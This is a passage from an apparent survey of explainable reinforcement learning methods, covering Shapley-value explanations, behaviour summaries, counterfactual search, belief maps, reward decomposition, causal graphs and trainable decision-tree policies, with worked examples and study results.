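The four conditions do not determine v(C). A trained policy needs all its inputs, so someone has to decide how it would act without some of them. One option is to average the policy over the states the agent visits that match the known features. Another is to treat the features as independent and fill the gaps with values from any visited state. For the mountain car, the second option could combine a position high on the left-hand slope with the top speed of a car crossing the valley floor. The agent never encounters such a state, and its output there may be meaningless. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley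 Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) notes that the popular software package SHAP uses the independence assumption, and that many earlier studies of agents had applied SHAP directly to a policy or a value function.

Averaging over matching states avoids impossible combinations, but it can also give credit to a feature the policy never uses, because of the information that feature carries. Filling in features independently gives such a feature exactly zero credit, so it is better for finding out which inputs the network uses.

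#### Behaviour, performance and prediction

More importantly, Beechey and colleagues separate three things that v(C) can measure: the agent's behaviour, its performance, and a prediction of its return. In the mountain-car example, v(C) is the probability of an action, so the example explains behaviour.

If the aim is to explain a prediction, v(C) is the average return that the agent's value function predicts for the states that match the known features. Beechey and colleagues show that the resulting credits do not measure how important a feature is to the agent, although researchers had often treated them that way. Their example is a grid with two rows of two squares and a goal above each column. Every move gives a reward of −1 and reaching a goal adds 10, so the return is 9 from the upper row and 8 from the lower. Going north is always best. In the lower row, learning the vertical coordinate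 reduces the predicted return from 8.5 to 8, so this coordinate gets a credit of −0.5. But the agent goes north whether or not it knows the coordinate, so its actual return is the same.

The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An optimal player always draws against an opponent who makes no mistakes, so the value function predicts a return of zero in every state. All nine squares therefore get zero credit, even when two of them show that the opponent is about to win and the agent has to block.

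SVERL-P, a method for explaining performance, takes into account that an agent with less information would act differently. In the local version, the agent lacks some features in one state but sees all of them elsewhere. In that state, it follows the average policy for the known features, and v(C) is the return it actually earns from there. The global version hides the features in every state.

In the Taxi task, an agent has to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. Before the pickup, knowing the passenger's location greatly increases the return. Knowing the destination reduces it, because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive to the destination with an empty taxi.

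A feature can also contribute differently to an agent's behaviour and to its performance. A road sign may be the only reason an agent turns left, but if both roads are equally short, the sign contributes nothing to performance. In one grid state that Beechey and colleagues examine, the horizontal coordinate raises the probability of the best action more than the vertical coordinate does. But the two contribute equally to performance, because the horizontal coordinate also makes the worst action more likely.

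Even performance credit does not capture every meaning of importance. *BXRL* (2026) points out that SVERL-P measures how useful it is to know a feature when making decisions, so a feature that strongly affects the environment can get no credit. For instance, wind could slow a car considerably but would get zero credit if the best action were the same in any wind. Beechey and colleagues caution that a Shapley value measures only how much a feature contributed, and that any explanation of why is a hypothesis that needs its own test.

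#### Making the calculation affordable

The number of groups doubles with every added feature. Explaining a single decision by Pensieve, the video-streaming agent with 25 inputs, would require about 33.5 million groups, and each group requires an average over many states. Explaining performance is even harder, because each combination of a state and a group defines a slightly different policy, whose return has to be estimated separately.

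*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces these separate calculations with neural networks that learn from examples. To explain behaviour, one network is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from a state with some features hidden. Because the hidden features are missing from its input, its most accurate prediction is the average over the states that match the visible ones, which is v(C). A second network outputs the Shapley values of all features at once. It is trained so that the values for any group of features C add up as closely as possible to v(C) minus the value with no features known. Explaining performance requires another network, which estimates the return for any combination of a state and hidden features.

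The researchers first tested the networks on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, which is small enough to calculate the exact values. The mean squared error of all the networks fell below 0.01. In larger versions with 24 to 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states, training the second network took between 710,000 and 780,000 updates, with no clear increase as the game grew. The accuracy of these explanations is unknown because nobody can calculate the exact values for games of this size, and the second network learned to match the output of the first, which could itself be wrong.

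A further change removes the first network. Each time v(C) is needed, training estimates it with the agent's action probability in one randomly chosen state that matches the known features. Single samples are noisy, but the errors average out over many updates. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training with exact values of v(C).

The networks can also learn alongside the agent, which would give developers explanations during training. In this experiment, the explanations became inaccurate when the agent improved suddenly, but the error stayed fairly low if the explanation networks were updated at least 10 times for each update of the agent. Beechey and Şimşek have not yet solved the problem of continuous states, such as the mountain car's position and velocity, where it is hard to know which combinations the agent visits. They also have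 not tested whether the explanations help people.

### Summaries of behaviour

Saliency maps and Shapley values usually explain a moment that somebody has already chosen. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, present an algorithm that chooses the moments, much as a sports scout might prepare a video of a player. It measures the importance of a state by the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

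I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A driver who misses a turn in a city can often take the next one, so the gap is small. Missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, so the gap is large.

The algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and calculates the importance of each state the agent reaches. It keeps a fixed number of clips and replaces the one with the least important state when the agent reaches a more important one. In Amir and Amir's experiments, a summary had five clips taken from 50 simulated games. Each clip covered 40 consecutive states, ten of them after the important one, to give the viewer context. The algorithm also left a gap of 50 states before adding another clip, so that the clips would not overlap.

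If the most important situations are all alike, the five clips will be too. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important, so a less important but different clip can stay. The comparison requires a measure of how similar two states are.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a 10-cent bonus for choosing the better agent. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Clips from the start were especially misleading about the best agent,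 possibly because it took more risks early on.

The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS was better than random clips across all the comparisons. The more diverse summaries improved on HIGHLIGHTS in the hardest comparison, between agents trained for 200 and 400 games, but made no significant difference in the other two. People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. Viewers of a short summary cannot tell what it leaves out, so they may believe they have seen enough.

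HIGHLIGHTS needs an agent's Q-values but does not depend on how the agent calculates them. If an agent outputs only actions or probabilities, someone has to estimate the Q-values separately, so the method is only partly agnostic. The Linear Model U-Trees described earlier also need Q-values and therefore count as an ad hoc method.

Because the summaries rely on the agent's own Q-values, they are also least dependable for badly trained agents, which are often the ones that most need inspection. If an agent has not learned that a situation is dangerous, its Q-values there may be almost equal, and the algorithm will leave the situation out. The formula is also weak in tasks with many actions, because almost every state then offers at least one terrible action, which makes the gap large even if the agent would never take it. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019)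 adds that clips with the largest gaps tend to show the agent at its best, whereas users also need to understand its limitations.

Despite these problems, HIGHLIGHTS remains a standard baseline, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it in a user study of written summaries. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) explain agents with two goals without ranking states by Q-value. One example is a simulated robot that should run fast but save energy. They divide recordings of the agent into segments of 20 steps and group similar ones. They then train one imitation of the agent on all the segments and other imitations that each leave out one group. If the imitation trained without the long leaps is slower but uses less energy, for example, this suggests that the agent trades energy for speed by leaping. The result depends on how well the imitations represent the original agent.

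### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations show a user what would have made the agent act differently, which none of these techniques does. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) recommend them for people without technical expertise because such explanations offer practical advice on what to change. They are common for classifiers, but Saulières finds that research on reinforcement learning has neglected them.

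Counterfactual explanations for a classifier usually give the smallest change to the input that would change the output. For example, a bank customer might learn that a loan would have been approved with a slightly higher income. Applying this approach to agents ignores that an agent has to get from one state to another. A car standing still at the bottom of a valley and a car crossing the same spot at high speed differ only in speed, but it takes many pushes back and forth to get from the first state to the second. Other states look similar but can't be reached at all. Chance events can also make a counterfactual invalid before the agent reaches it.

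Early methods for agents produced counterfactual states with generative neural networks. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) presents a method that redraws an Atari screen so that the agent would choose another action, but it needs access to the agent's internal parameters. A later method, GANterfactual-RL, needs only recorded states and the actions the agent chose in them. It trains one network to turn, for example, a state in which the agent goes left into one in which it goes right, and another to distinguish generated states from real ones. Neither network learns whether the agent could reach the new state from the original one.

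#### How RACCER searches

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search for a sequence of actions instead of an altered state. The user provides the current state x and an alternative action a′, as in the question "Why didn't you shoot?" The method looks for a sequence A that leads from x to a state x′ in which the agent would choose a′. It scores each sequence on three quantities, all of which should be low:

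- Reachability, R, is the number of actions in the sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- Fidelity, F, is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose these actions itself. RACCER estimates this probability from the Q-values.
- Stochastic uncertainty, S, is 1 minus the probability that the agent really chooses a′ after the sequence. RACCER estimates it by running the sequence several times.

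The total score is L = w₁R + w₂F + w₃S, where the weights reflect how much each quantity matters. In an invented example, all the weights are 1, the maximum length is 20 actions, and a two-action sequence leads to the desired choice in 9 out of 10 runs. The agent would choose the two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. Then R is 2/20 = 0.1, F is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 and S is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, for a total of 0.8.

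Fidelity excludes explanations that are true but unrepresentative. Suppose an agent needs either a red or a blue key to open a door, and nearly always takes the blue one. The explanation that it would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key may be true, but it is little help in understanding how the agent normally behaves.

There are too many sequences to check them all, so RACCER builds a search tree with the current state at its root. In each of 300 rounds, it follows branches to a state at the edge of the tree, using a rule that balances good scores against exploring rarely visited branches. It then tries every action from that state, adds the resulting states to the tree and uses their scores to update the branches that led there. After the last round, it discards all states in which the agent would not choose a′ and returns the remaining state with the lowest total.

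Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent must line up with a dragon and shoot it, while trees and walls that block its path can grow back. GANterfactual-RL always produced a state, but only 76% of its states were possible under the rules, and the agent chose the desired action in only 58% of them. It often added or removed trees, which the agent cannot do at will. RACCER scored 100% on both measures by design, because it takes every state from the simulator and discards those that lead to the wrong action. The comparison may also have disadvantaged GANterfactual-RL, which its developers designed for images. A user study comparing the two methods gave more mixed results.

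RACCER's main weakness in this test was that it found no counterfactual in about a quarter of cases. Of these 123 failures, 80 involved actions that a well-trained agent would never take in that situation. For example, a good agent has no reason to go left if the dragon is at the far right. It would be useful to tell a user who asks why the agent didn't go left that it never would with the dragon there, but RACCER's search returns nothing.

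Gajcin and Dusparic call RACCER fully model-agnostic because it does not need the agent's internal parameters. But its fidelity score uses Q-values, and its search needs a simulator that can start from any state. The need for a simulator is probably the greater obstacle outside of games, because a real street, unlike a grid world, is hard to return to an earlier state.

#### Looking back, and a larger test

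The original RACCER describes how future actions could lead to a different decision. But after an accident, an investigator wants to know what should have been different beforehand. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) adds RACCER-Rewind, which goes back several steps and tries other actions from there, and RACCER-Advance, which still looks forward. Both replace the original's search tree with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of action sequences and keeps the better ones.

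The researchers tested all the versions on a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations, where the agent decides how many bikes to move and between which stations. A state has 38 features, including bike numbers, weather and shortages. They explained 100 states selected, as in HIGHLIGHTS, for a large difference between the best and worst actions. Every method found a counterfactual in 99% of cases. The tree search averaged 191 seconds per explanation, compared with 71 for RACCER-Rewind and 35 for RACCER-Advance. GANterfactual-RL took less than a millisecond, but it first needed more than half a day of training, and 18% of the states it generated broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold.

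The success rate was high partly because the researchers accepted any state in which the agent would act differently, rather than requiring a particular alternative action. An action includes the number of bikes moved, so moving four instead of five could count as a different action.

The counterfactuals also differed from the original states in many features. Of the 38 features, the tree search changed 31% on average (about 12) and RACCER-Advance changed 57% (about 22). Demand and other conditions keep changing while the agent acts, so even a state only a few steps away can differ in features that have nothing to do with the decision. A user who sees 22 differences knows that the agent could reach this state and would then act differently, but still has to work out which of the differences changed its action.

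## Methods built for one kind of agent or training algorithm

A trained Q-learning agent estimates how much reward will follow each action, but these estimates, called Q-values, do not record which events should bring that reward. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that, in general, nobody can recover these events from the Q-values afterwards. To explain what an agent expected to happen, developers have to collect this information while the agent learns.

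The best argument for ad hoc methods is that they can answer questions an outside observer can't, because they read or change the learner itself. However, developers usually have to retrain the agent, and a method written for one learning algorithm may be useless for an agent trained with another.

### What Q-values leave out

The proof uses a task with two decisions. From the start, the agent moves to an upper or a lower state and earns nothing for the move. In each of these states, one action earns 2 points, the other earns 1, and both end the episode. Without discounting, both opening moves have a Q-value of 2, because that is the best possible return by either route. Someone who sees only this number cannot tell which route the agent expects to take. The same reasoning applies to any algorithm that reduces the future to a single value.

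The theorem covers only tasks with more than one optimal policy, and it rules out only inferences from the values themselves. Anyone with a copy of the environment can still run the agent from the start state and watch what it does. Yau and colleagues reply that they want to know which future states contributed to the Q-values during training, and these can differ from what a simulation shows. They trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experiences. Compared with a well-trained agent, it overestimated its chance of going over 21 after drawing a card, which explains why it stopped drawing too early. A simulation would miss this mistaken expectation because it would show what really happens after a draw.

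The missing information may also be elsewhere in the agent's network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The agent's memory is also laid out as an 8 × 8 grid. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the memory values for one square whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes were far more accurate than probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers could steer the agent along a different route by altering the corresponding memory values. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also used probes to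 predict an agent's moves, on hard levels where a short-sighted strategy fails.

So researchers can sometimes recover an agent's expectations after training, without changing how it learns. But Bush and colleagues had to guess in advance which concepts the agent might use, and their task was easier because the agent's network had a separate set of memory values for every square of the board, which few agents have.

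### Recording expected states

Yau and colleagues' own method adds a second table to a Q-learning agent. For each state and action, this *belief map*, written H(s, a), lists how often the agent expects to visit every state and take every action from then on, with later visits counted for less. The agent updates it together with the Q-value:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a) ]

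Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the new state s′. The update is the ordinary Q-learning update with a record of the visit in place of the reward. In the task from the proof, both moves have a Q-value of 2, but the map for moving up contains a visit to the upper state and the map for moving down contains a visit to the lower one.

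Multiplying each expected number of visits in the map by the reward for that state and action, then adding the results, gives exactly the Q-value. This can be proved by induction. Both tables start at zero, so the equality holds before training, and every update preserves it by changing both tables in the same proportions. In the mountain car task, where each step has a reward of −1, a Q-value of −100 without discounting would correspond to 100 expected visits. The map would show how many of those visits the agent expects to make to the left-hand slope.

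Yau and colleagues tried the method on the Taxi task. Early in an episode, the map showed several possible routes on top of each other, which narrowed to a single shortest path as the taxi neared its goal. When they compared the maps for the best and second-best actions, they found a real instance of the ambiguity described in their proof, with two different routes that were equally good. In another state, the comparison showed that the second-best action would leave the taxi stuck where it was.

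The map matches the Q-values exactly only when both are stored in tables that start at zero. A deep Q-network starts with random parameters, so a second network has to learn an approximate map. Yau and colleagues warn that the approximation could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and, in extreme cases, to hold the wrong party accountable.

The size of belief maps is another obstacle. Taxi has 500 states and 6 actions, so the agent needs 3,000 Q-values. A complete belief map has 3,000 entries for each Q-value, or nine million in total. Yau and colleagues consider the method best suited to small tasks whose states are easy to picture. For larger tasks, they suggest recording a limited set of human concepts instead, such as whether a chess piece is pinned.

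The outcomes in a belief map have been called "intended", but "expected" would be more accurate. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a stricter definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some alternative action would make that alternative just as good for the agent. Suppose a robot surgeon operates to save a patient, but the patient dies from the surgery. Withholding surgery would not become an equally good choice if it also guaranteed the patient's death, so the robot did not intend the death. A belief map could list death among the expected outcomes of surgery, but it would not show whether death was the robot's aim or a risk.

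The map also adds up visits over the whole future, so it doesn't show their order. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) addresses this by learning the expected outcome at each future step, including for actions the agent would not choose.

### What retraining costs

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, apply the same step-by-step idea to rewards. Their network outputs the expected reward at each of the next N steps and one total for everything later. In their example, a drone can follow a path with four coins worth 1 point each or a path with a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are similar, at 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the chest. The separate predictions are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for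 the coins, and four zeros followed by 3.26 for the chest. The drone prefers the coins because they come sooner.

Towers and colleagues used existing Atari agents as teachers for new agents with the larger output. The new agents trained first on recorded play and then for 4 million steps in the game. In one set of runs, where the new agents predicted 25 steps ahead, they scored at least as well as their teachers.

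| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Training was about 10% slower per step and took around seven hours on one graphics processor, so computing time is a weak objection to retraining at this scale. A more serious objection is that the explanations describe the new agent, whose Q-values were close to the teacher's but did not match them exactly. A developer can replace the old agent with the new one, but an investigator who wants to know why the old agent caused an accident has only an explanation of a similar agent.

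The explanations showed that a Space Invaders agent predicted a reward about every eight or nine steps, which fits the rate at which it can shoot. In the submarine game Seaquest, waiting instead of firing delayed the next predicted reward but made no difference in the long run, so the agent would probably fire a moment later. Towers and colleagues note that nobody has shown that methods based on future states, such as belief maps, work in environments this complex.

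### One Q-value for each type of reward

Predicting when rewards will arrive does not reveal what they are for. Reward decomposition does, because the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward. The total Q-value is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where c runs over the types. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use these parts to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Suppose a spacecraft is coming down to land and can fire its left or right engine. The numbers are invented.

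| Reward type | Left engine | Right engine | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Landing | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Crash | −1 | −5 | +4 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | +2 |

The left engine scores one point worse than the right on both fuel and landing, but the agent prefers it because it scores four points better on crashes. Suppose that a safe landing earns 10 points, a crash loses 50 and there is no discounting. The agent then expects to land 90% of the time and crash 10% of the time if it fires the right engine. If it fires the left engine, it expects to land 80% of the time, crash 2% of the time and run out of time before doing either in the remaining 18%. The totals of 5 and 3 alone would not show that the agent is giving up some landings to avoid crashes.

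Some tasks have ten or more reward types, too many for a user to compare at a glance. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which contains the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined, plus the fewest disadvantages needed to show that every listed advantage is necessary. In this example the disadvantages add up to 2, so the crash advantage is enough by itself. Without it, the left engine has nothing in its favour, so either disadvantage is enough to show that the crash advantage is necessary. Fuel and landing are tied at one point each, and the method breaks the tie alphabetically, so it lists fuel. The user learns that a lower risk of crashing outweighs the extra fuel, but not that the spacecraft is also less likely to land, which many users would consider more important.

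Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the method on Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task, with eight reward types. Four were *shaping rewards*, extra rewards that guide the agent during learning, such as a penalty for high speed. Close to the landing pad, speed and distance from the pad determined almost all the agent's choices, and the rewards for landing and crashing hardly mattered. The researchers had expected avoiding a crash to matter most there. An agent like this may land well in training while relying mostly on the shaping rewards its designers added.

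#### When the split changes the agent

The separate Q-values are accurate only if they all assume the same future behaviour. The algorithm that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total Q-value in the next state, and then moves each part towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward of type c. They prove that with tables, all the parts converge to the correct values for the optimal policy.

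An earlier algorithm, HRA, was designed to speed up learning. It calculates each part's Q-value as if the agent will next take whichever action is best for that part alone. In the lander example, the fuel value would be calculated as if the engines stay off, and the landing value as if they bring the spacecraft down safely. The sum is too high because no single course of action achieves both. In Juozapaitis and colleagues' tests, HRA never learned to land. Its agent in effect crashed on purpose to avoid the penalties for fuel and speed. In a grid world, the agent stood directly below a treasure and kept moving into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, and the separate Q-values wrongly implied that the agent could still collect some gold first.

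HRA did better on a driving task in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), where the agent learned about as well as one trained on an undivided reward. But this does not establish that the separate values are correct, and the explanations depend on those values.

One way to protect the agent is to keep the added parts out of its decisions. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) trains a separate model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward. The predictors learn from the agent's experience but never choose an action. In the paper's example, a robot takes what looks like a detour, and a user asks why it did not go up. The system simulates both routes, compares the influence of each reward source along them, and answers that going up would risk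 a fall down the stairs. In a human study, people given these explanations predicted the agent's behaviour better than people given other standard types.

However, each predictor treats its reward as positive, even if it is a penalty, and assumes that the agent will next take the action that leads most strongly towards it. The predictors therefore do not divide the agent's Q-value into parts. The stairs predictor, for example, estimates how much the stairs could matter from a given position, even though a careful robot may have almost no chance of falling.

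#### Rewards that do not split

Many tasks have only one type of reward, so there is nothing to decompose. The mountain car loses one point per step, CoinRun rewards only reaching the coin, and an agent that learns Go from wins and losses is rewarded only for the result of a game of hundreds of moves. In other tasks, only part of the reward can be usefully divided. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) values footballers' actions by splitting the reward into tactical features. All the defending players receive the same defensive reward at any given moment, so the defensive part doesn't show which of them deserves the credit.

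Milani and colleagues point out that if the reward does have parts, designers normally need to separate them before training. *TalkToAgent* (2025) reduces this work by having a language model read the reward's program code, identify its meaningful components and rewrite the code to report each one separately. Running the trained agent with the new code then gives the expected reward from each component without retraining, but this requires a simulator. If the code contains only a single term, such as one point for a win, the language model has nothing to separate.

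### Causal models and "why not?" questions

Reward types also don't show how an action produces its benefit. In the strategy game StarCraft II, supply depots let a player support a larger army, which can later destroy the enemy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains actions by following such chains of cause and effect.

A person first draws a graph showing which quantities influence which others, and labels each link with the action that produces the influence. For a simplified version of StarCraft II, the graph had nine variables and four actions. While the agent trains, a regression model for each link learns the size of the effect from the agent's recorded experience. One model might use the number of workers to predict how many depots there will be after a building action.

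Suppose a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks, where soldiers train. The system answers in four steps:

1. It records the current situation, which includes 12 workers, 1 supply depot and 2 barracks.
2. It follows the links from each action to the goals. Depots and barracks both increase the number of allied units, which in turn destroy enemy units and buildings.
3. It uses the learned equations to estimate the conditions under which building a barracks would be the right choice. In this example, the agent would need 3 depots.
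4. It compares the two situations and keeps only the differences, which leaves 1 depot against 3.

A template turns the result into the explanation that the agent prefers to build a depot because it wants more depots, and that its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. This explanation leaves out the most useful detail, that the agent would have needed three depots before a barracks made sense. The goal doesn't help explain the choice either, because a barracks would also serve it.

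A deeper problem is that these graphs describe how actions affect the game, and the agent's policy has no direct role in producing the explanation. If an agent built depots out of a meaningless habit, the graph would still produce the sensible-sounding explanation that depots lead to a larger army and a victory, even though that was not why the agent built them.

Madumal and colleagues checked the models by using them to predict the agent's next action. Accuracy was about 95% in StarCraft II but at best 70% for the mountain car. It was only 57% for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous actions the method handles poorly.

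#### The StarCraft study

The researchers recruited 120 people online and split them into four equal groups. Everyone watched five short clips of the agent playing. One group received no explanations. Another could ask "why?" and "why not?" and learned which variables an action was likely to increase. The other two groups could ask the same questions and received causal explanations, simple ones for one group and more detailed ones for the other. Then everyone watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so the maximum was 16.

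| Explanation | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Causal, simple | 10.90 |

The simple causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than relevant variables (p = 0.034). Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the people without explanations learned very little from the videos. The gain of 2.4 points equals about one more correct prediction out of eight. The detailed version was not significantly better than no explanation.

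Satisfaction also rose, though less consistently. People rated the simple causal explanations higher than the relevant variables for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction, but only the rating for sufficient detail was significantly higher than with no explanation. People's ratings of how well they understood the agent did not differ significantly, even though their predictions had improved.

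Trust did not rise significantly on any of the four measures: confidence, predictability, reliability and safety. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player. In the second case, the lack of an increase would be a good result.

#### Learning the graph from data

Drawing the causal graph by hand takes expertise, and a missing link leads to a wrong explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the links from data and can handle continuous actions. But someone still has to describe the environment as separate variables, which is hard if the agent sees only pixels. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains a causal model alongside the policy, and reports that its explanations varied 82% less across similar states than randomly assigned importance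 scores. This is a weak baseline, since random scores wouldn't be expected to be stable.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) fits its causal model after training, using recordings of the agent's play. The method doesn't read the agent's network or change how the agent learns, so it could also count as agnostic. Its main test is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which each side controls many units at once. A graph like Madumal and colleagues' would work poorly there, because its links between actions and effects would mostly repeat the game's rules, such as the rule that attacking units damage buildings.

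Experts choose the variables, such as the number of workers or enemy barracks. For every pair of variables, a statistical model predicts how one will change if the other is higher or lower while the rest stay the same. CausalXRL draws a link between two variables if at least 97.5% of its estimates of the effect have the same sign. One graph summarizes all the recorded games, and a *local* graph shows the strength of each link in a particular situation. In one example, blue barracks lead to more blue ranged units, which reduce the number of red heavy units. In the recording, a ranged unit from the new barracks does later destroy a heavy unit.

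The researchers measured how faithfully the graphs represent the agent's behaviour by using them to predict its actions. They compared the results with those of a linear model and a decision tree that had no causal structure. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
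| PongDuel | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

CausalXRL did best in the three harder tasks, and built its graph at least eight times as fast as two standard methods for finding causal links. But the test left out cases where the graph showed no cause for the agent's action. Accurate predictions also don't prove that the links are causal. The method assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both ends of a link, and the researchers had to include the time elapsed in the game to avoid some false links.

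Some links also depend on how strict the test is. In one MicroRTS graph, five links disappeared when Zhang and colleagues moved from a 90% to a 95% interval, and three more at 99%. The last three included both links between blue heavy units and blue ranged units, a pair the paper uses elsewhere to illustrate a trade-off in the agent's strategy.

In the expert study, eight people with at least seven years' experience of strategy games predicted what would happen next, both with and without the local causal graph. Without the graph, they could look back at earlier states and see Shapley values. They gave 8 correct answers out of 8 with the graph and 4 out of 8 without it. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory. Some questions were also close to what the graph displays. One was which type of allied unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and the graph links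 heavy units to the types they affect.

The experts gave the local graphs average ratings between 4.0 and 4.75 on a five-point scale for confidence, predictability and reliability. They didn't rate the Shapley values this way, so the study can't show whether the graphs increased trust. One expert mistook the trade-off between heavy and ranged units for a contradiction until an experimenter explained it.

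Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as a readable substitute for the agent's behaviour and do not claim to recover its internal reasoning. The computer now draws the links, but they say that the method still depends on experts to find suitable variables and would be hard to extend to hundreds of variables.

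## Policies that people can read

Intrinsic methods aim for a policy that a person can follow from the state to the action, whereas the methods in the last two sections explain policies that nobody can read. To get a readable policy, developers can either train a small tree, formula or program directly on the task, or train a neural network first and then distil it into a simpler model.

As with the distilled mountain-car rule, a copy of the network is only an approximate account of the agent unless it replaces the network and becomes the agent. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) distilled a network that played a simplified version of Pong into a tree. The tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen, a fault the network did not share. They repaired the tree and then proved that it never loses. The proof covers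 only the tree, so the network may still have other undiscovered faults.

### Learning a tree directly

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the result, and moves every parameter slightly in the better direction. This doesn't work for an ordinary decision tree. Suppose a tree for the mountain car tests whether the velocity is above 0.02. Moving this threshold to 0.0201 makes no difference to a car travelling at 0.03, so the gradient there is zero. At the threshold itself, the action changes abruptly, so the gradient is undefined. The choice of feature has no gradient either, because there is no halfway point between testing the velocity and testing the position. Programs have the same problem, since a small edit to a program that drives a car well can make the car hit a wall.

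Gradient descent can train a *soft* tree, in which every test sends the state down both branches with different weights. But every leaf contributes to every action, which makes the tree hard to read. Developers can convert it into an ordinary tree after training, but the converted tree often performs much worse. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) reports soft trees that reached the maximum of 500 points on Cart Pole but averaged 128 after conversion.

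Their own method, SYMPOL, uses an ordinary tree throughout and approximates the gradient instead:

1. The tree starts with seven levels of tests, or 127 tests and 128 leaves. Each test stores a score and a threshold for every feature, and uses the feature with the highest score.
2. To carry out a test, SYMPOL subtracts the threshold from the feature's value and puts the difference z through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives a number between 0 and 1. It then rounds this number. For a velocity of 0.03 and a threshold of 0.02, σ(0.01) is about 0.5025, which rounds to 1, so the answer is yes.
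3. The answers lead to a single leaf, which determines the action.
4. To calculate the gradient, SYMPOL ignores the rounding and the selection of the highest score. The logistic function has a slope everywhere, so the algorithm can work out which way to move the threshold.
5. After training, SYMPOL removes tests whose answers are already settled by earlier ones.

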